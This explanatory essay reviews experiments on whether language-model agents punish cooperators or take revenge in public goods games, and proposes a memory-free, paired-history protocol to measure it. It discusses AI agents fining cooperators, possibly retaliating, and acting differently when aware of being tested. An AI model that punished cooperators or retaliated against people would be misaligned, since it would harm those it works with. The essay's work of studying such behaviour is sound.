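The prompts that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues used contained several of the traces that make retaliation possible. Each agent could see how much punishment it had received in the last five rounds, and the reasons it had written for its own earlier decisions. It could also see how much each anonymous agent had contributed, and how much punishment that agent had given and received.

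If only one agent had punished anyone in a round, all of its targets could work out how much that agent had contributed. To take revenge, they would have to find it again under a new number. This design allows blind revenge, much as the No Revenge version of the game in Rennes did, where people saw how others had been punished but not who had punished them.

However, there was little punishment to avenge. The table compares each model's ratio of punishments to rewards with the ratio from a human experiment by Özgür Gürerk and colleagues.

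| Players | Punishments per reward |
| --- | --- |
| People | 1.66 |
| GPT-4o | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.05 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.06 |
| o1-preview (one run) | 0.08 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.50 |
| o1-mini | 0.60 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning (one run) | 0.88 |

Every model rewarded more than it punished. Low antisocial punishment in such a game wouldn't show that agents are forgiving, since hardly anyone had provoked them. The ratios of reward to punishment also don't show the total amount of punishment or who received it.

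One o1-mini agent did receive heavy punishment. It contributed 10 tokens in round 1 and reported a loss of about 11 for the round. It had kept 10 tokens and received another 20 for sanctions, so it must have lost more than 40 by giving and receiving them. It could have spent at most 20 of those itself, so others must have assigned it at least eight punishment points.

The agent later wrote that the others had contributed around 10 tokens as well. If so, some of this punishment may have been antisocial, and it can't have been revenge because it happened in the first round. The paper doesn't show who punished the agent or how much they had contributed.

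The agent moved to the group without sanctions in round 2 and stayed there in round 3, citing the fines it had received. It didn't retaliate, but in a standard public goods game it couldn't have left, and it might have punished someone instead.

### Did messages make cooperators into targets?

Madmoun and Lahlou come closest to reporting punishment of cooperators. In one test, they let agents exchange messages before contributing. Contributions rose from 48% to 71% of the maximum, but average earnings fell from 184.4 tokens to 127.5. Madmoun and Lahlou say earnings fell because agents who signalled cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment.

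They infer this from the fall in earnings, which may come from comparing games of different lengths. In another version, with a multiplier of 4 instead of 1.6, agents who exchanged messages contributed everything and earned 480.0 tokens. Full contribution yields 80 tokens per round in that version, so 480 is exactly the total for six rounds without punishment. Ten rounds would have yielded 800, so each agent would have had to lose 320 tokens to punishment even though everyone contributed fully.

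The games without messages must have been longer, because the agents earned more than six rounds could have paid at their reported contribution rates. If the games with messages lasted six rounds in both versions, the apparent increase in punishment disappears:

| With a multiplier of 1.6 | Without messages | With messages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average contribution per round | 9.6 | 14.2 |
| Earnings per round before punishment | 25.8 | 28.5 |
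| Loss to punishment per round, if both games lasted ten rounds | 7.3 | 15.8 |
| Loss to punishment per round, if the game with messages lasted six | 7.3 | 7.3 |

(The losses include both the fines agents received and what they spent on fining others.)

The calculation assumes that the reported contribution rate is the average share of tokens contributed. It can't prove that the games had different lengths, but the claim about punished cooperators is too uncertain to rely on heavily until someone checks the game logs.

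In a smaller test with OpenAI models, players who all gave nothing may have fined each other. Without messages, these models had a reported cooperation rate of zero and earned an average of 192.1 tokens. Each would have earned 200 by keeping everything for ten rounds, so they apparently lost about eight tokens each to punishment. If nobody contributed anything, all the fines count as antisocial under the "same or more" definition.

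### Punishment that the design dictates

In an experiment by Warnakulasuriya and colleagues, agents punished cooperators because their instructions told them to. The researchers gave Llama-3-70B four strategies from a mathematical model of how cooperation evolves. One strategy, the "moralist", always cooperated and punished both defectors and anyone who failed to punish when they should have. Another, the "easy-going cooperator", always cooperated but never punished, so moralists had to punish it.

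This would be antisocial punishment by the usual definition, since both sides had cooperated equally. But the agents almost always followed their assigned strategies, so the experiment shows that the model can follow such instructions, not that it would punish cooperators on its own. A formula outside the model also decided when an agent switched to a more successful strategy.

The experiment illustrates that someone may punish cooperators for leaving the work of punishing to others. Human studies could easily mistake this motive for revenge or hostility. Someone with this motive might well start punishing only after seeing free riders go unpunished, just as an avenger starts only after being fined.

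Li and Shirado ran 100 trials per model in which the model could punish someone who had been uncooperative, either towards the model itself or towards a third party. Punishing cooperators wasn't possible, but the two cases give a rough comparison between personal grievance and disapproval:

| Model | Punished someone who wronged the model | Punished someone who wronged another player |
| --- | --- | --- |
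| GPT-4o | 13% | 98% |
| o1 | 4% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 74% | 81% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 100% |

None of these models punished more often when it was the victim, and GPT-4o and o1 punished far less often. If personal grievance were the main motive, one would expect the opposite. But the two games may differ in more than who the victim was, and an agent that readily forgives a free rider might still retaliate against someone who fined it.

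### Agents that expect retaliation

Agents mention revenge, mostly as something to avoid. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had GPT-4o classify agents' reasons for their decisions. Among the models that became more cooperative over time, about 31% of the explanations for punishing or rewarding mentioned a wish to avoid retaliation. The classification had no separate category for taking revenge, so the results can't show how often agents gave that as a reason.

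In Madmoun and Lahlou's experiment, a Mixtral agent decided not to punish anyone in the first round because doing so "may initiate a cycle of retaliation". The agent hadn't yet seen anybody retaliate in that game, though its context included lessons from earlier games.

If agents often hold back for this reason, they will impose fewer fines, and there will be less revenge to observe even among models that would take it. But an agent's written reasons may not have determined its choice, and neither experiment tested whether agents punish more when retaliation is impossible.

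## How should a test for language-model agents close these channels?

A test can rule out revenge by having an agent make each punishment decision in a new context that contains no trace of an earlier fine. To measure revenge, the researcher can then compare two copies of the agent, one with a fine in its context and one without. None of the five punishment experiments with language models made this comparison, so the design below is a proposal that combines the controls from human experiments with recent work on running behavioural experiments on language models.

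### A protocol without revenge

The game keeps the rules of the sixteen-city experiment. For each punishment decision, the program does the following:

1. It starts a new context that contains only the rules and the current contributions. The agent can't reread earlier rounds or its own old reasoning.
2. It switches off persistent memory, so that no summary or note from an earlier game can enter the context.
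3. It gives each player a separate context. No player can then read another's decision or reasons, even within the round.
4. It draws new labels for the players and lists them in random order, so that neither a name nor a place in the list can identify an earlier punisher.
5. It sets the contributions itself and allows no messages. The agent can't recognise a punisher by a habit of giving 17 tokens or by an odd turn of phrase. An earlier fine also can't change what the agent contributes.
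6. It ends the game after the punishment stage and never shows anyone the result. The agent can't work out its fines from its earnings, and there is no later round in which to retaliate or benefit from deterrence.

Some of these steps overlap. For example, an agent with a completely empty context couldn't follow a label from an earlier round. But random order still helps, because models react to details that shouldn't matter. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2025) describes an experiment in which changing "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' moral preferences. If an agent tends to punish whoever is listed first, a fixed order could make this look like hostility to one kind of player.

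Teo used a version of step 5 to study contributions. He told the agent how much the other three players had given, at eleven levels from 0 to 20 tokens, and asked for its own contribution twenty times at each level. To study punishment, the program could state that the agent gave 10 tokens and the others gave 4, 10 and 16. Every agent would then have one free rider and two possible targets of antisocial punishment, so differences in contributions couldn't explain differences in punishment.

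The contribution figures should be real, because experimental economists try not to deceive their subjects. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) lists avoiding deception among the principles that researchers should consider carrying over from human experiments. A program can do this by first collecting real contributions from copies of the model and then choosing combinations that suit the test. The agent still has to take its "own" contribution on trust, since it has no memory of making one.

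These six steps leave pre-emptive retaliation possible. As with people, researchers could test for it by comparing the usual game with a version in which only one player can punish. (The comparison isn't perfect, because an agent that is the only possible punisher may also feel more responsible for disciplining the group.)

The software around a model can undo the protocol without the researcher noticing. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, recommends using the API rather than the chat website, where memory features and custom instructions may add text. He also warns about research software that saves a reply and returns it whenever the prompt is repeated. This wouldn't reveal a fine to the model, but a researcher who requested fifty answers could get copies of a single reply.

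### Putting one fine back

The protocol measures how much antisocial punishment remains without revenge. It doesn't measure how much revenge would add, but a researcher can do that with a paired-history comparison, which runs copies of one agent on histories that differ only in whether the agent was punished, or by whom.

A language-model agent's state is mostly text, which a program can save and copy, so an experimenter can return the agent to the moment before it learned of a fine. This isn't possible with a person, and testing someone twice doesn't help because they remember the first test during the second. Human experiments therefore compare different people, some of whom received a fine. With enough people and random assignment, this gives a fair estimate of the fine's average effect, but it can't show what the same person would have done without the fine.

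Suppose four agents have made their contributions and finished a first punishment stage. Before one of the agents is told about any fines, the program saves its context and makes three copies. Each copy then receives a message with the same wording but different numbers, and can punish the other three agents. The means in the last column are invented.

| Copy | Tokens lost to other players' punishment | Tokens lost in a lottery | Mean antisocial points it then assigns |
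| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Punished | 9 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Lottery | 0 | 9 | 1.0 |
| No loss | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |

The agent contributed before the program copied it, so contributions can't differ between the copies. The copies also share any earlier rounds, and the punished copy is exactly as poor as the lottery copy.

In the notation of the payoff formula, the number of antisocial points that agent $i$ assigns is

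$$A_i = \sum_{j \neq i,\; c_j \ge c_i} p_{ij}$$

Write $\bar A^{P}$, $\bar A^{L}$ and $\bar A^{N}$ for its mean in the punished, lottery and no-loss copies. Then

$$\text{revenge} = \bar A^{P} - \bar A^{L} = 1.4 - 1.0 = 0.4$$

$$\text{reaction to the loss} = \bar A^{L} - \bar A^{N} = 1.0 - 0.9 = 0.1$$

$$\text{remainder} = \bar A^{N} = 0.9$$

The three parts add up to 1.4 points, so revenge, at 0.4, accounts for about 29% of the antisocial punishment by the punished copies. Without the lottery, a researcher would subtract 0.9 from 1.4 and attribute 0.5 points to revenge, including the 0.1 that is a reaction to losing tokens. The regression on the sixteen-city data couldn't separate that reaction from revenge.

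The 0.9 isn't necessarily hostility to cooperation. It could include confusion, pre-emptive retaliation and imitation of people in published experiments.

The same method can distinguish kinds of revenge. The program could tell one copy that the player who gave 16 tokens fined it, and tell another that the player who gave 4 did. If the punishment shifts to whichever player the copy was told had fined it, the revenge is targeted. The program could tell a third copy that the fine came from someone who has since left the group. Any extra punishment of the remaining players would be displaced revenge.

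### Does the fine change anything besides the grievance?

Unlike a lottery, a fine also shows an agent that someone in the group is willing to punish, and perhaps that punishing is normal here. Models seem especially likely to draw inferences like this. Lin describes an experiment by Gui and Toubia in which a model estimated whether a customer would buy a product. When the price went from $5 to $8, the model apparently treated competitors' prices and other market conditions as having changed too, so the estimated chance of a purchase at first rose with the price.

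One remedy is to add a fourth copy that loses nine tokens in the lottery and is told that another player lost nine tokens to punishment. This copy has evidence that people punish but no fine of its own to avenge. If it assigned 1.2 antisocial points on average (again an invented number), 0.2 of the 0.4 points would be a reaction to seeing punishment, and the other 0.2 would depend on being the victim. The fourth copy might still punish on the other player's behalf, so this comparison may not fully isolate revenge.

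Gui and Toubia's solution was to tell the model about the experiment and what it varied, which restored a plausible relationship between price and purchases. But an agent that knows it is being tested for revenge may behave differently, so adding another comparison copy seems safer here.

### A precedent from edited conversations

Researchers have already edited conversation histories to study other behaviour. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, took conversations in which a user gave a model a task bit by bit. They kept the user's messages, replaced the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged" and let the model write its final answer again.

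Over 2,973 conversations, this raised the average score by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1, but scores rose by 0.223 on tasks that required calling the right software functions and fell by 0.133 on programming tasks. In the punishment game, the average effect could likewise be zero if some agents retaliated after a fine and others became more cautious. Researchers should therefore report the effect for each starting situation as well as the average.

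Replacing a long reply with one word also shortens the context, which could change the answer. Li and colleagues checked this on 264 conversations by repeating the filler until it had as many words as the original reply. The effect was 0.068 with the long filler and 0.069 with the short one, so length seems unlikely to explain their result, though the repeated filler is an unusual text. The punishment messages avoid this problem because they differ only in two numbers.

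Replaying a conversation with a different reply keeps the user's later messages the same, though a real user might have written something else. Similarly, a replayed punishment game would miss any reaction Anna might have to Dan's revenge. This doesn't matter for a single decision straight after the fine, because the other players have no chance to react in between. To find out whether a fine starts a feud, the researcher would have to let the game continue in every copy, and the result would then depend on all four agents.

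### Repeated answers are not extra participants

A thousand decisions from one model aren't equivalent to decisions by 1,000 people, because they all come from the same weights. If they also come from the same prompt, they share whatever is peculiar about that situation, such as a particular set of contributions. Lin notes that answers to the same prompt may be independent draws from the model's possible answers if each is given in a new context. Even then, they reveal little about how the model would answer other prompts and nothing about other models.

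*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of unwanted behaviour in language models, counts a prompt, its paraphrases and all the answers to them as a single unit. Counting every answer separately would have inflated the sample size more than a hundredfold for one of its measurements.

For the paired-history comparison, the natural unit is the starting state, meaning one saved context with its own history and contributions. Suppose there are $M$ states, and the program asks for $K$ answers from each of the three copies in every state. The researcher averages the answers within each copy and calculates the revenge in state $s$:

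$$d_s = \bar A_s^{P} - \bar A_s^{L}$$

The estimate of revenge is the average of the $M$ values of $d_s$. Its standard error is their standard deviation divided by $\sqrt{M}$. To see what more answers would achieve, it helps to split the error into two parts:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_B^2}{M} + \frac{\sigma_W^2}{MK}}$$

Here $\sigma_B$ is how much revenge really varies between states. $\sigma_W$ is the standard deviation, within a state, of the difference between an answer from the punished copy and the answer paired with it from the lottery copy. The table uses invented values of 0.6 for $\sigma_B$ and 2.0 for $\sigma_W$.

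| Starting states | Answers per copy in each state | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 50 | 0.15 |
| 20 | 500 | 0.14 |
| 200 | 5 | 0.08 |

Spreading the same number of answers over 200 states instead of 20 nearly halves the estimate's error, whereas collecting ten times as many answers from the original 20 states barely reduces it.

With 20 states and 50 pairs of answers per state, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.4 points of revenge runs from about 0.1 to 0.7. Treating all 1,000 pairs as independent would narrow it to about 0.3 to 0.5. If the reaction to the loss has a similar standard error to revenge, its estimate of 0.1 can't be distinguished from zero.

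The states need to come from separate sessions. A single early event can shape a whole game, so twenty states from one session might all reflect the same feud. When Liu and colleagues let agents read 80 past rounds, cooperation sometimes differed widely between repeated runs of the same setting, with a standard deviation that reached 24 percentage points for Llama-4-Scout.

A result from one model applies only to that model, even if the test covers hundreds of states. Lin recommends treating comparisons of fewer than about five models as describing only those models. *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators*, a methodological guide from 2025, also advises comparing different model families, versions and sizes.

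### Randomness between copies

Repeated answers may still be needed at temperature zero, the setting at which a model should always choose its most probable next word. Lin writes in *From Prompts to Constructs* that this setting gives nearly perfect consistency. He is more cautious in his workflow paper, because small numerical differences and unannounced model updates can still change the output.

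One run per copy is clearly too few to decide whether a particular agent retaliated. At temperature zero, Li and colleagues ran 60 of their single-reply edits three times and classified each result as better, worse or unchanged. Only 43 of the 60 got the same classification every time. A random selection might have been more stable, because they had picked the edits with the largest effects in the first run, and some of those effects were probably large by chance.

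Temperature zero is also unusual outside the laboratory. The researcher could use the model's normal setting for the main test and repeat it at zero. All the copies need the same setting, and the program should run them in a random order. If it ran all the punished copies on Monday and all the lottery copies on Tuesday, a difference caused by a model update on Monday night could be mistaken for revenge.

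With access to how the model picks its words, researchers can reduce the noise further. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) describes a way to replay an agent with an edited prompt and the same random draws. The model chooses the word $v$ with the highest value of

$$\log p(v) + g_v$$

where $p(v)$ is the word's probability and $g_v$ is a random number. In the punished and lottery copies, the probabilities may differ, but the random numbers stay the same. An agent that punishes in one copy because of an unlikely draw will then tend to do the same in the other, and the difference between them becomes less noisy.

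This works best if the agent gives only its decision. If the copies write out their reasoning, one different word near the start can shift the text that follows, so the shared random numbers no longer apply to the same words. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) criticises word-by-word replay and instead compares the meaning of the agents' actions, which doesn't require access to the model's internals. Punishment points are simple actions, so researchers can compare them directly, even for commercial models.

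Shared random numbers reduce only $\sigma_W$. They don't make up for having too few starting states.

### Checking that the controls worked

The most direct way to check the protocol is to give the program that builds the prompts two invented sessions, identical except for a fine, and compare its prompts for the next decision character by character. Any difference means that information about the fine has leaked into the prompt. This check doesn't require a model, but it can't detect text that a company's software adds after the prompt leaves the researcher's computer.

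Asking the agents can help with that. After a session with real fines, the program starts a new context as usual, lists three candidates and asks the agent which of them fined it earlier. With random labels and order, and contributions unrelated to who did the fining, an agent without a clue should be right a third of the time. Over 200 questions, about 95% of the results from pure guessing should fall within

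$$\frac{1}{3} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\frac{1}{3} \times \frac{2}{3}}{200}} \approx 0.33 \pm 0.065$$

An accuracy of about 27% to 40% is consistent with guessing. An accuracy of 50% would mean that something in the context identifies the punisher.

If the agent identified the punisher 35% of the time, the context could still be revealing the punisher in some cases. If it did so in 5% of cases and the agent guessed in the rest, the agent would be right about 37% of the time. A leak would have to affect about 10% of cases to raise the expected accuracy to 40%. The 200 questions should also come from different sessions, because questions from the same session aren't independent, just as repeated answers from one person don't count as extra participants.

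The question could affect the agent's punishment decision, because the agent would learn from it that someone had fined it. The program should therefore ask a separate copy of the agent that makes no punishment decision.

In the paired-history comparison, the agents should understand how many tokens they lost and why. Researchers can check this by asking separate copies. If the punished copies often attribute their loss to the lottery, a small difference between the groups could mean that the agents misread the message, not that they are forgiving.

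#### Do the agents understand the payoffs?

Wang and colleagues reviewed twelve published experiments with language models and found that nearly all of them left out comprehension questions. For antisocial punishment, it matters most whether the agent understands that the target's contribution benefited it. If the agent gave 10 tokens and the others gave 4, 10 and 16, useful questions include:

- How much more do you receive because one player gave 16 tokens and not 6? (Four tokens.)
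- You assign two points to that player. How do your earnings and theirs change? (You lose two tokens and they lose six.)
- Can assigning points raise your own earnings in this game? (No.)

These questions should again go to separate copies of the model, because discussing costs could change the decision that follows. Correct answers show that the model can work out the payoffs from the prompt, but not that it does so when deciding whom to punish.

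Counting unreadable answers as zero punishment, as Teo's program did, makes punishment look rarer. Wang and colleagues discarded invalid answers, asked again and recorded how many there were. But discarding them can also bias the comparison if the punished copies refuse to answer more often than the lottery copies, so the researcher should report the number of invalid answers separately for each copy.

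The answer format can also affect results. Wang and colleagues tested four models in a set of games, including a public goods game, and found that replacing an open answer with a list of options significantly changed the results of all four models in about half of the games. A careful test would therefore use both formats and check whether the estimate of revenge stays similar, even if the overall level of punishment changes.

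#### Is the model remembering published experiments?

To test for recall, the researcher can make the same game harder to recognise by removing the word "punish" and changing the familiar amounts. The four players might become farms that share water for irrigation, with 60 units each instead of 20 tokens. The incentives stay the same if every amount triples and the return from the pot remains 0.4.

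Lin recommends such rewording for psychological tests in general. In Lin's example, GPT-4 correctly answered 97.5% of one set of questions about false beliefs when a story placed an object in a box, but none when the story placed the object on the box.

A difference between two descriptions doesn't prove recall, though, because models sometimes react to trivial changes. The researcher should write perhaps ten descriptions that resemble the published game and ten that disguise it. The results should vary within both sets if the model is merely sensitive to wording, but differ consistently between the sets if it is imitating published results. Asking separate copies of the model which experiment each description resembles would also help check that the disguise works.

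One weakness of this test is that a story about farms may bring in ideas about neighbours and droughts. Using several unrelated stories reduces the risk that one of them drives the result. If a model's developers publish its training data, researchers could also search the data for descriptions of the game. The 2025 methodological guide mentions this advantage of open models.

A researcher could easily try many wordings, formats and settings and report only the most dramatic result. Lin therefore recommends registering the main comparison in advance. For this test, that comparison would be the difference between the punished and lottery copies, averaged over a fixed set of wordings.

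### Should the test include memory?

One objection to the protocol is that people use agents with memory. An agent that negotiates for a company or works in a team may keep its conversation history, notes about colleagues and records of past disputes. A test that deletes all of this seems to measure the behavior of a kind of agent nobody uses.

The evidence partly supports this objection. In Liu and colleagues' trust game, Gemma-3-12B cooperated 51.2% of the time when it could read two past rounds and 9.5% when it could read 80. Models generally cooperated very little in this game without any history, so a test without memory could be a poor guide to how an agent behaves when it remembers the last two rounds. Lin similarly warns that the temperature settings that give the most reliable measurements may be the least representative of ordinary use.

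But the two conditions answer different questions. The test without memory asks whether the agent punishes cooperators when nobody has provoked it. The test with memory asks how much it punishes them after a realistic history, whatever the reason. A researcher who runs only one of the tests can't answer both questions, as three invented models show:

| Model | Mean antisocial points in a new context | Mean antisocial points with its usual memory |
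| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| B | 0.1 | 1.4 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.3 |

Models A and B look the same with memory, but deleting records of old fines could remove at most about a third of A's antisocial punishment and might remove almost all of B's. Model C looks harmless with memory, perhaps because a record of good behaviour makes it less likely to punish. It could still punish generous strangers when it joins a new team and has no record of them. Researchers should report the results with and without memory side by side, because both matter when deciding where to use a model.

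The condition without memory is also less unusual than the objection implies. Every agent starts without a history of the people it will meet, and some programs send each job to a model in a new context.

Deleting a memory removes more than the fines, so the difference between the two columns doesn't measure revenge. The paired-history comparison can isolate the effect of the fine while keeping the test realistic. The researcher lets agents play with their usual memory, saves their states, and then changes only the record of the latest loss.

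"With memory" also needs a precise description, because an agent that reads the full transcript may behave differently from one that reads a short summary. If a company changes how its agents store past interactions, the result with memory may no longer apply, even if the model stays the same.
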